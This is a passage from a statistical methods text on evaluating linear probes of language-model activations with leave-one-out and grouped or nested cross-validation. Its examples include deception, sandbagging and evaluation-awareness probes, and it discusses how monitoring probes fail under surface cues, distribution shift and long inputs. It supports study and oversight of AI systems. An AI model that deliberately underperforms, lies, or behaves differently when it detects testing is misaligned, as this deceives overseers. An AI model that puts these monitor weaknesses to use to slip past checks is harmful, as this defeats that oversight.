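Several studies have measured how much the choice of split matters. Most used five folds or a single held-out set, so the effects would probably have been larger with leave-one-out.

Yen's probe on Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case of contrast pairs. It detects whether a passage conflicts with the model's knowledge, and its 852 training activations come in pairs, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, accuracy was 24% with the random split, far below chance, and 56% when Yen kept pairs together.

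The other probing studies found much smaller gaps. A random split puts questions about the same document in both training and test data, and in *Confidently Wrong* this raised AUROC only slightly.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish models fine-tuned on correct answers from copies fine-tuned on wrong ones. Grouping the examples by question hardly changed the results.

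| Study | What related examples share | Result with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Yen | A source example, with opposite labels | Accuracy of 0.24 instead of 0.56 |
| *Confidently Wrong* | A document | AUROC up to 0.03 higher |
| Zolfaghari | A question | AUROC up to 0.019 higher |
| Goel and colleagues | An arithmetic problem | AUROC within 0.003 |

Signal strength explains much of the variation. The probes of Zolfaghari and of Goel and colleagues had an AUROC above 0.99. A same-label relative cannot raise an AUROC that high by much, and an opposite-label partner has little influence if the concept itself changes the probe's score a lot. Yen's layer 8 had almost no signal, so the partner determined most predictions. A small gap for an almost perfect probe therefore does not justify using random splits for a weak one.

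The effect of duplicates also depends on the type of classifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) found that duplicate texts raised the accuracy of classifiers that sort purchases into categories by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. The largest gain was for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training text. A fine-tuned language model gained about half as much. These classifiers take text as input, not activations, but the formula for a single relative suggests that a weakly penalised probe with more features than examples is near the nearest-neighbour end of this range. Because the gain varies, there is no standard correction to subtract from a published score.

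### Choosing the groups

Each held-out group should differ from the training data in the same way that new texts will when the probe is in use. If the probe will be used on sentences from new templates, the groups should be templates. If it will be used on new paraphrases of requests that are already in the training data, holding out whole requests makes the error estimate too high. Grouping does not correct for other, broader differences between the labelled examples and the texts the probe will be used on.

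Goel and colleagues grouped examples by arithmetic problem, but the twelve template functions still appeared in both training and test data. Grouping by template would be stricter, though the estimate would be imprecise with only twelve groups. They also held out one of five types of arithmetic error at a time, another strict test. The AUROC fell from 0.99 or more in ordinary cross-validation to 0.92 in the hardest case.

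The audio study by Rahul and colleagues kept speakers separate between training and test data for every task except speaker identification. Grouping by speaker makes no sense for that task, because a probe cannot identify a speaker who is absent from its training data. The probe's accuracy on that task was 99.7% at its best layer, while chance is 0.2%. This result shows only that the activations separate known speakers, so a probe might still fail to tell unfamiliar speakers apart.

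A random split could also have been very misleading on their other tasks. A speaker's dialect region is the same in every recording, so a probe that recognises the speaker can get the region right without detecting any dialect. The part of the corpus they used has 462 speakers, and the activations have 3,840 features. With more features than speakers, the earlier argument about perfect fits implies that, for any assignment of regions to speakers, some linear probe gives the assigned region for every speaker's average activation. When the training and test sets shared no speakers, the dialect probe had a macro-F1 score (an average over classes that combines precision and recall) of only 0.25, against 0.035 for always guessing the most common region. A random split would probably have given a far higher score.

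Some datasets have several types of overlapping groups. In TIMIT, the speech corpus in that study, every speaker reads the same two sentences, so folds with separate speakers still share text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) has a similar problem. It keeps all responses to a prompt together, but the same made-up identifiers can appear in both training and test prompts. It therefore repeats the evaluation for one model with groups based on those identifiers. Merging all linked examples into one group is safest when few links exist. In TIMIT, this would put every example in one group, because the two shared sentences connect all speakers. The alternative is to hold out one speaker's recording of a sentence and drop all other recordings of that speaker or sentence from training.

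Researchers can also search for unexpected links between examples. Zolfaghari found highly similar or identical activations on both sides of a split in a control experiment, and had to regroup the data. The matrix K from the ridge shortcut contains every inner product between examples, so after centring, a few lines of code can list the most similar pairs that the grouping separates. Another quick check is to compare leave-one-out with leave-one-group-out on the same probe. If the two estimates differ by more than their standard errors in either direction, related examples are affecting the leave-one-out estimate, and only the grouped estimate applies to texts from new groups.

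## What if the labels or the population differ from what the theory assumes?

Under most such differences, leave-one-out still gives a valid estimate of the probe's error on new examples that the researcher collects, filters and labels in the same way, provided the examples are independent. But this is not the error the researcher meant to measure, and it can be low even when the probe has learned the wrong concept or would fail on the text it is meant to monitor.

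### One linear score and independent noise

Rahnama Rad and colleagues write the joint distribution of labels and activations as

$$q(y, x) = q_1(y \mid x^\top \beta^*)\; q_2(x)$$

where $\beta^*$ is a fixed weight vector. The label depends on the activation only through the weighted sum $x^\top \beta^*$, and the rest is chance, independent from one example to the next. In a logistic model, for instance, the probability of a positive label is $1/(1 + e^{-x^\top \beta^*})$.

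Their bound for ridge-penalised logistic regression holds without this assumption. Their results for squared error, a robust loss and Poisson regression assume a specific label model to limit how large the labels can get, but labels of ±1 are already limited. Bellec's theorems on ALO rely on the single weighted sum, so exact refits are safer when the true relationship may be more complicated.

Suppose a concept holds when exactly one of two independent properties is present, each property has its own direction in the activations, and no direction represents the combination. If all four combinations are equally common, the logistic loss on the whole population is lowest when every weight is zero. A probe trained on a sample will therefore have an error rate near 50%, and the leave-one-out estimate will correctly be close to that. The activations still contain enough information for a small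 nonlinear classifier to compute the label, so a high leave-one-out error for the linear probe isn't evidence that the model fails to encode the concept.

Real models show a similar pattern across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements from false ones. Statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" became almost perfectly separable in the early layers. Arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" became so only in much later layers, probably because the model first has to compute the answer.

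*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* includes a simulation close to the size of a typical probe problem, with 100 examples and up to 4,000 features. With a nonlinear term added to the labels, ridge regression tuned by GCV or leave-one-out still predicted about as well as ridge regression with the best possible penalty. The test was mild, however, because one of the two nonlinear terms had at most about 2% of the variance of the linear part.

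### Labels from a judge model

Many probe datasets take their labels from a language model acting as judge. Leave-one-out then estimates how often the probe disagrees with the judge. Write e for the probe's true error rate, η for the judge's and d for the rate at which they disagree. If the two make mistakes independently on a yes-or-no label,

$$d = e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\,\eta, \qquad e = \frac{d-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

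If the probe disagrees with a judge on 14% of examples and the judge is wrong on 5%, the probe's true error rate is 10%. Leave-one-out overestimates the error here because it counts the probe as wrong whenever the probe is right and the judge is wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a probe learns from the judge's mistakes as well as from its correct labels. If the judge marks long answers as deceptive and the activations encode length, the probe can learn to do the same. Without independence, e can lie anywhere between |d − η| and d + η, which in the example is 9% to 19%. In the worst case, the probe copies the judge perfectly, so the leave-one-out error estimate is zero while the true error rate equals the judge's.

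Published figures usually measure how much judges agree, not how often they are right. The honesty-related behaviours that Jalal-Kamali studied have no correct answer by design. Six language models judged every response, and the label was the most common verdict among the five that had not written the response. The probe with 8,192 features was trained on 100 examples labelled this way for whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask for clarification instead of answering.

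Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 among the judges on the kind of response that provided those labels. That figure covers all six categories in the scoring guide, not only the one the probe predicts. When Jalal-Kamali repeated the judging on 216 responses from across the study, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same, but only 86.6% did when the judges no longer saw a note on what each item was meant to test.

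For a yes-or-no label, 96.3% agreement between two runs would correspond to random mistakes in about 2% of labels. The agreement rate does not show how often the judges make the same mistake in every run. A researcher has to check labels by hand to find those mistakes, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. For example, five mistakes in 100 checked labels give an exact binomial 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for a judge's error rate.

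### A surface cue that tracks the label

A probe can also have a low error because it has learned a cue that correlates with the label and is easier to detect than the concept. Suppose the cue matches the label in 95% of the examples, and the probe has learned only the cue. Its leave-one-out error is about 5%, which is an accurate estimate for new examples of the same kind. On text where the cue is unrelated to the concept, the probe's error rises to 50%.

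Poulis and colleagues trained a truth probe on simple statements about cities, and it was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because a match makes a negated statement false.

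In the middle layers, the probe generalised well to negated statements. The researchers measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the first direction's share was about 0.38 and the second's was about 0.1. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in later layers the second direction had the larger share. Leave-one-out on the original statements would have given nearly the same excellent score at layer 7 as in the middle layers.

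Probes may also use likelihood as a cue, because true statements are often the ones people are likely to write. The LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Among the probes that transferred well to other datasets, 94.6% captured more than likelihood. A commenter who helped create the city statements suggested negated statements as a further test, since the true ones tend to be unlikely. For negated city statements, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63, yet truth probes on LLaMA-2-70B often still worked.

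### Control tasks and baselines

A control task measures how well a probe can learn labels unrelated to the concept. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the method in 2019 for probes that label single words. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well on new sentences only by memorising which word had which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

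For a probe that reads whole texts, a researcher could give every template or topic a random label and see how well the probe predicts it for held-out texts. If it does almost as well as on the real labels, and those also vary mainly between templates, the real score may reflect little more than recognising templates. (A permutation test, which the next section covers, shuffles the labels of single examples and so removes this structure.)

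To find out which cue a probe relies on, a researcher needs a baseline that uses only the suspected cue, because a control task does not identify the cue. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish test prompts from real use. Their chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions.

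Those baselines make length and punctuation unlikely as the main explanation, but they don't cover vocabulary or format. The researchers noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure. They also picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset, so 0.816 is somewhat optimistic. A classifier trained on word counts would be a stricter baseline.

Jalal-Kamali used a different model as the baseline. An identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which did not produce the responses, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.72, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and even a small model represents that. The probe on the 70B model reached 0.87. Without the baseline, the full improvement over chance, from 0.5 to 0.87, would have looked like information about the 70B model's upcoming response. Part of the difference between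 0.72 and 0.87 may still come from the larger model representing the prompt in more detail.

### Ambiguous cases left out

Researchers often remove examples that are hard to label. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had GPT-4o mark each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous ones. Leave-one-out on the remaining responses gives a valid estimate of error on clear cases, but a deployed monitor also has to score ambiguous ones.

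If a share a of the population is ambiguous, the overall error rate is

$$e_{\text{all}} = (1-a)\,e_{\text{clear}} + a\,e_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

If 20% of cases are ambiguous, and a probe gets 5% of the clear cases and 35% of the ambiguous ones wrong, its overall error rate is 11%. If the error rate on the ambiguous cases is unknown, the overall rate could be from 4% to 24%. More clear examples would not narrow this range.

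Some ambiguous cases have no right answer, so an error rate has no meaning for them. Reporting how many of them the probe flags is still useful, since each flagged case may take up a reviewer's time.

### Balanced samples and rare positives

Probe datasets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, while the behaviour of interest is rare in use. This affects precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With π for the share of positives in the population, TPR for the share of positives the probe flags and FPR for the share of negatives it flags,

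$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For a probe that flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives:

| Share of positives | Error rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 5.05% | 15.4% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.5 |

The error rate falls slightly as positives become rarer, even though the alarms become almost useless. If 1% of examples are positive, a probe that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%.

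Leave-one-out remains usable here, because TPR, FPR and AUROC do not depend on the class shares as long as the examples within each class are typical of that class in use. The researcher can estimate TPR and FPR from the held-out predictions and put the expected π into the formula. An average loss can be corrected by weighting the examples. If the sample is balanced but 1% of cases in use are positive, each positive's held-out loss is multiplied by 0.02 and each negative's by 1.98 before averaging.

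The corrected precision is much less certain than the balanced one. If the probe flags five of 100 held-out negatives, the same calculation gives an FPR interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. At 1% positives, even if the TPR is exactly 90%, the precision could be anywhere from 7% to 36%. Extra negatives are usually easy to get, and they narrow this range far more than extra positives do.

The probe's probabilities need correcting too. If a probe is well calibrated on balanced data, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With 1% positives the odds are 99 times lower, so the same score means a probability of about 8%. For similar reasons, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses its alarm thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on harmless traffic count most, rather than by plain accuracy.

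### Truth and deception probes on other datasets

Reweighting works only if the examples within each class stay the same. When the texts change, results can fall sharply. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios, then tested it on two datasets in which the model is involved in insider trading and one in which it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset. Probes trained on each test dataset's own data reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

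The original probe relied on the wrong directions. When the researchers used labelled target data to select 8 to 15 principal components, then trained on role-playing data using only those components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. When a language model chose the components by reading example texts for each one, without seeing any target data, the AUROC was 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

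In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. In five-fold cross-validation, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional, also transferred well to the other four. But the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion.

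It was equally low when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on that dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, probably because it had partly learned factual truth with the sign reversed.

A probe trained on all these datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on a single dataset miss it. This result is good evidence about what the model encodes, but it doesn't show that the combined probe would work on a new kind of lie, because every kind in the test was also in the training data.

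In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes that predict the correctness of a model's answers transfer across seven datasets. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the other general-knowledge datasets, but not on biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, while a probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse.

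The two studies also disagree about how to compare probes. Azizian and colleagues point to low cosine similarities between the weight vectors, mostly below 0.5. Ying and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. The weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It cannot predict transfer to a new population in advance, because one of the two probes must be trained on labels from that population.

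Other results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical transformations of them and to short question answering. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and tested them on 18 datasets. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. However, this measure can overstate how well a probe generalises. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 62% of the time, guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy.

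Those probes had 400 training questions and 5,120 features, a setting where leave-one-out is most attractive. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference between the class averages for the covariance of the activations, did better than simpler methods on the dataset it was trained on and clearly worse on others. A researcher who used leave-one-out on one dataset to compare methods would have favoured the method that transferred worst.

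### Holding out whole datasets

No form of cross-validation within a single dataset can detect these failures if no example in it separates the concept from the cue. In a set of city statements without negations, a probe for truth and a probe for matching cities with countries give the same answer on every example, so they have the same error in every fold of every split. Splitting by group helps only if the relation between cue and concept differs between groups.

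Holding out whole datasets can expose such a cue, but only if the held-out dataset doesn't share it. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies about geography had a perfect AUROC on lies about science and history, but all three datasets used the same template for lying. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the template, and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

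An average over a handful of datasets is also very imprecise. The three transfer results of Yoo and Skapars have a mean AUROC of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If the three were a random sample of possible targets, a 95% interval for the average would run from 0.39 to the maximum of 1. Real benchmarks are also not a random sample. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 81% of the prompts in a role-playing deception dataset as tests, 94% in a sandbagging dataset and 100% of those about insider trading. Leaving out one such dataset at a time cannot show how a deception probe behaves in ordinary conversations.

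AUROC also doesn't detect a shift that raises or lowers all scores equally. Suppose the scores of negatives are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and the alarm threshold gives 5% false positives. If every score on the new population is one unit higher, the AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to 26%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* guards against this by using different distributions for training, choosing thresholds and testing. Its test data include long inputs, which were absent from the training data and on which existing kinds of probe did poorly. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can easily miss harmful content in long inputs, since 50 harmful tokens in an input of 10,000 are only 0.5% of the tokens averaged.

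Checking the false-positive rate needs no new labels when positives are rare, because most alarms on randomly chosen real traffic are then false and the alarm rate is close to the false-positive rate. For the probe in the earlier table, with 1% positives, the alarm rate would be 5.85% and the false-positive rate 5%. Measuring the share of positives that the probe misses is harder, because it requires confirmed positives from the population where the probe will run.

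## Can leave-one-out be used to choose the penalty, the layer and the token position?

Leave-one-out is a good way to choose a probe's settings, but the lowest error estimate in a search usually understates the selected probe's true error. This bias is small when the search is over the penalty, but can exceed ten percentage points when it is over many layers with 100 examples. To report the selected probe's error, a researcher has to repeat the selection inside the cross-validation or test the probe on separate examples.

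### Tuning the penalty

Write LOO(λ) for the leave-one-out estimate at penalty λ and Err(λ) for the out-of-sample error. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the penalty with the lowest estimate and $\lambda^*$ the one with the lowest true error. Since LOO($\hat\lambda$) is at most LOO($\lambda^*$),

$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat\lambda) - \mathrm{Err}(\lambda^*) \leq \left[\mathrm{Err}(\hat\lambda) - \mathrm{LOO}(\hat\lambda)\right] + \left[\mathrm{LOO}(\lambda^*) - \mathrm{Err}(\lambda^*)\right] \leq 2\sup_{\lambda}\left|\mathrm{LOO}(\lambda) - \mathrm{Err}(\lambda)\right|$$

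*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* uses this argument for GCV. If the estimate is off by at most 0.01 at every penalty, the selected penalty's error is at most 0.02 above the lowest error at any penalty, and its reported estimate is off by at most 0.01.

The estimate has to be accurate at all penalties at once, not just at each fixed λ, because $\hat\lambda$ depends on the data and could fall where the estimate is worst. The result by Patil and colleagues mentioned earlier guarantees this for ridge regression. Their proof bounds the slopes of the estimated and true errors as functions of λ. If neither slope exceeds D and the penalties on a grid are δ apart, the difference between the two curves at any point between grid points is at most Dδ larger than their largest difference on the grid. A fixed number of grid points therefore covers the whole range,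 and the difference at each of them shrinks to zero.

In a simulation with 6,000 examples and 12,000 features, both estimates followed the true error closely over the whole range of penalties. The best penalty could be positive or negative, depending on how the signal lined up with the feature covariance, and both estimates recovered it very well.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful for probes. The first is that the labels are linear in the features, though a later paper by Patil and colleagues on the full distribution of errors drops this requirement. The second is that the eigenvalues of the feature covariance stay between fixed limits, which rules out a dominant direction. The simulation described earlier from *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* suggests that violating the second assumption matters little, because tuning worked well there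 even though one direction had 9% of the variance at 4,000 features.

For logistic probes, the theorem by Rahnama Rad and colleagues applies at each fixed penalty. It extends to a grid of ten penalties if we multiply the bound on the mean squared gap by ten, since the largest of ten squared gaps cannot exceed their sum. The multiplied bound is very conservative, because neighbouring penalties give almost the same held-out predictions.

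The earlier case of 100 balanced coin-flip labels and 4,096 independent features shows how small the effect can be. Changing the penalty does little more than rescale the held-out scores, so the error rate is about the same at every penalty and searching over penalties barely biases it. The log loss, however, depends on the scale. If the scores happen to agree with the labels slightly more than half the time, the search picks a scale that lowers the estimated loss and raises the true loss. For a probe without an intercept, the resulting gap averages about 0.01, compared with a loss of 0.69.

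Tuning the penalty also helps on real activations. Gao and colleagues found that it raised test accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.5 percentage points across 36 combinations of model and dataset, compared with a fixed penalty equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. Log loss is a safer criterion for choosing λ than pooled AUROC, which tends to select weak penalties.

Tuning even one number can bias an error rate when the sample is small. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, detected environmental, social and governance topics in sentences from company reports and news. For one of their methods, setting the decision threshold on the 500 test sentences instead of 500 separate ones raised the reported accuracy by 1.3 points on average and by 3.8 points in the worst of 24 cases.

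### The best of 80 layers

Searching over layers gives many more chances of finding a high accuracy by luck. With 100 balanced examples and no signal, each layer's estimated accuracy has a mean of 50% and a binomial standard error of 5 points. If the estimates for 80 layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be 2.43 standard errors above the mean, or about 62%. With the standard error of 6.4 points calculated earlier for leave-one-out on coin-flip labels, it would be about 66%.

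Layers in a real transformer are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers usually have similar activations. If two layers had the same matrix K of inner products, a ridge-penalised probe would get identical held-out scores on both, so trying both would not increase the selection effect.

If the accuracies of every pair of layers have the same correlation q, the expected excess of the best layer is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-q}$. The table gives the average accuracy of the best candidate when none has any signal, using the binomial standard error of 5 points. The last row is for 80 layers with five token positions each.

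| Candidates | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| 80 | 62.1% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| 400 | 64.8% | 60.5% | 54.7% |

Correlation between the layers' scores removes only the inflation that comes from picking the best layer. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores tend to be too high or too low together, but each score still has a standard error of 5 points.

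When the layers carry a real signal, the selection bias depends on how similar their true accuracies are. If one layer is truly 90% accurate and the rest are 70% accurate, the best layer almost always has the lowest estimated error, and that estimate has almost no selection bias. The bias is largest when many layers are about equally accurate, but then the choice among them hardly matters. Selection therefore tends to bias the reported error more than it worsens the choice of layer.

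### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the search. For a search over layers, token positions and penalties, it works as follows:

1. Split the examples into outer folds and hold one out.
2. Run the entire search on the remaining examples, for instance by computing the leave-one-out log loss of every combination of layer, position and penalty.
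3. Refit the winning combination on all of these remaining examples and score the held-out fold with it.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the held-out losses.
5. Run the same search once on all the examples to obtain the final probe.

The held-out examples never influence the choice of the probe that scores them, so luck in the search cannot lower their loss. The search may select different layers in different outer folds, which is acceptable because the estimate describes the search and not one particular layer. The selected layers are still worth reporting, because if they differ in all ten of ten folds, the data do not identify a best one.

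For a ridge probe, both loops of nested cross-validation can use leave-one-out without refitting. The shortcut for holding out two examples gives the score of example j under a probe trained without i and j. Averaging the loss over every j other than i gives the inner estimate for the search that excludes i. With 80 layers, ten penalties and 100 examples, this requires 800 inversions of a 100-by-100 matrix, which take well under a second. But leave-one-out in the outer loop still has its distributional bias, so folds that match the class ratio exactly are better for AUROC.

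Combining the layers avoids having to choose one. Hazenoot and colleagues trained one ridge probe per layer and fed all their scores to a small logistic regression. They used an inner five-fold loop to train the logistic regression only on scores for examples that the layer probes were not trained on, and an outer five-fold loop to measure the accuracy of the combination. They fixed both penalties in advance.

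With enough labels, a single three-way split can replace nesting. Gao and colleagues trained on 64% of the examples, chose the penalty λ and the best layer on 16%, and tested on the remaining 20%. They then had to reduce λ when refitting on the first two parts together, because their loss is an average over the examples and the same λ therefore acts as a stronger penalty when there are more of them. Leave-one-out almost avoids this problem, since each refit uses only one example fewer than the final probe.

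### A permutation test that repeats the search

A permutation test asks whether the best score could have arisen if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire search, records the best score and does this many times. If b of B shuffled searches score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Each shuffle has to use the same label order at every layer and position. The shuffled searches then have the same correlations between layers as the real one, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many independent candidates there are. The test is valid even if the best score comes from a search without nesting, because selection inflates the shuffled scores in the same way.

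Shuffling the labels also accounts for distributional bias, because it preserves the class counts. If leave-one-out gives useless probes an AUROC of 0.3, the shuffled scores will centre on 0.3 too. For a ridge probe the test takes little computation, because K does not depend on the labels and the inverted matrices can be reused for every shuffle.

A small p-value shows only that the labels and activations are related, and a surface cue would also produce such a relation. The test assumes that any order of the labels was equally likely. When examples come in groups, the researcher should shuffle the labels in a way that preserves the groups, for example by swapping the two labels at random within each contrast pair.

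### A probe with 8,192 features and 100 examples

Jalal-Kamali nested the choice of penalty but not the choice of layer. The probe predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would answer a prompt with a clarifying question, as the model did for 42 of the 100 prompts. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token before the response, at every fourth of the 80 layers. For each of these 20 layers, stratified five-fold cross-validation measured the balanced accuracy of a ridge-penalised logistic probe, and an inner cross-validation loop chose its penalty. A permutation test repeated this procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels per layer.

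Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, with a peak of 0.866. At every layer from 16 onwards, it was higher than in all 200 of that layer's shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, for each layer.

The paper describes no correction for testing 20 layers. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.10, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles, which cannot produce an uncorrected p-value below 0.005. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 399 shuffles. Comparing the peak score with the best layer's score in each shuffle could give a corrected p-value as low as 0.005 with only 200 shuffles. If every layer used the same shuffles, the saved scores are enough to compute this p-value.

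Selection is very unlikely to explain the result. Layer 0 scored 63%, which is 2.6 binomial standard errors above chance, but it apparently did not beat its shuffled scores. If the usual 5% threshold applied, those shuffled scores must have had a standard deviation of nearly eight points, rather than the five expected from a binomial distribution. Even with that spread, the best of 20 independent useless layers would average only about 65%.

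The peak accuracy is slightly inflated. The 11 layers on the plateau each have a binomial standard error of about 3.6 points. If they were equally accurate and independent, their scores would typically span 11 or 12 points, but they span only about four. This suggests that the correlation between layers is about 0.9 and that choosing the best layer inflates the accuracy by about two points. Even if the accuracy is taken as 0.85, the middle of the plateau, it is still 13 points above the baseline from the 1B model.

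Two probes may also have similar held-out scores but differ in other ways. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 prompts into halves and compared two ways of finding a steering direction, fitting each on one half and testing it on the other. The difference between the class averages had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96, while a ridge-penalised direction had 0.96 and 0.91. But the class-average directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the ridge directions. For steering, that stability is a better reason to prefer the class averages than any difference in AUROC.

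### Choices made outside the nesting

In other studies, researchers have chosen layers or prompts using the same data on which they reported scores. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes to recognise test prompts, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC, and they reported AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same dataset they had used to choose the layers.

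The trained probe was the best of 80, whereas the random-direction control's AUROC of 0.517 comes from the layer already selected for the trained probe. A fairer control would also use the best of 80 random directions. The four strongest probes all came from layers 23 and 24, which suggests a real difference between layers, but they were all evaluated on one dataset, so the same chance effects could have raised all four scores. The later results on other datasets do not have this layer-selection bias.

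Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, chose the layer where clusters of activations best matched the 28 emotion labels, then reported probe scores at that layer. They warn that the scores are descriptive and not a fully nested estimate. The selection effect is probably small with 36,308 Reddit comments, but the score gives every emotion equal weight, and the rarest, grief, has only 39 examples. They chose the token position more cautiously, by comparing positions on one small model and using the best position for the other six models.

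Hazenoot and colleagues handled the layers carefully but chose the prompt around each sentence partly by accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences, which they acknowledge makes the scores optimistic. With that many sentences, the standard error at 86% accuracy is about 0.8 points, so even picking the best of nine equally good prompts with independent errors would inflate the score by only slightly more than one point. With 100 sentences, it would inflate the score by about five points.

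### Tuning with a handful of examples

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tuned probes on training sets of two to 1,024 examples. It chose among ten settings for each method by cross-validated AUROC, using leave-two-out for the smallest samples. With four examples, two of each class, there are only four ways to hold out one of each. Unless scores are tied, each split gives an AUROC of 0 or 1, so the average can take only five values. Many settings will share the top value, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

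The reported scores are still sound, because they come from separate test sets with at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average. The study also used layer 20 for all its main experiments, because the standard methods did best there across 113 datasets. With that many datasets, chance results on any one of them had little influence on the choice.

One of its experiments shows that a larger search can make the final probe worse. The researchers started with five standard methods and added probes based on sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. With plentiful, balanced data, validation picked the new probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. The researchers did not use validation to choose a method when they had corrupted the training labels or changed the kind of text in the test set, because the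 validation data no longer represented the test data.

### Centring, scaling and principal components

Preprocessing the activations can leak information between folds even when it ignores the labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing the whole dataset before cross-validation can bias the estimate in either direction, because the held-out examples help determine the transformation and new examples do not. Seven of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation had preprocessed their data this way, and a well-known statistics textbook describes the practice as safe. Moscovich and Rosset recommend computing the transformation from the training examples in each fold, then applying it to the held-out ones.

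**Centring** is harmless if the probe has an unpenalised intercept, which absorbs any shift shared by all activations. Without one, centring can make random labels look perfectly predictable. After centring on all n examples, the activations sum to zero, so the held-out activation is minus the sum of the others. A probe that fits all the other labels exactly therefore gives it the score

$$x_i^\top \hat{w}_{-i} = -\sum_{j \neq i} y_j$$

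With exactly balanced labels of ±1, this score equals $y_i$, so the leave-one-out error is zero whatever the labels mean. In the simplest case, with one positive and one negative example, the two centred activations are exact opposites. If the classes are unequal, every score shifts by the same amount, so the AUROC is still 1.

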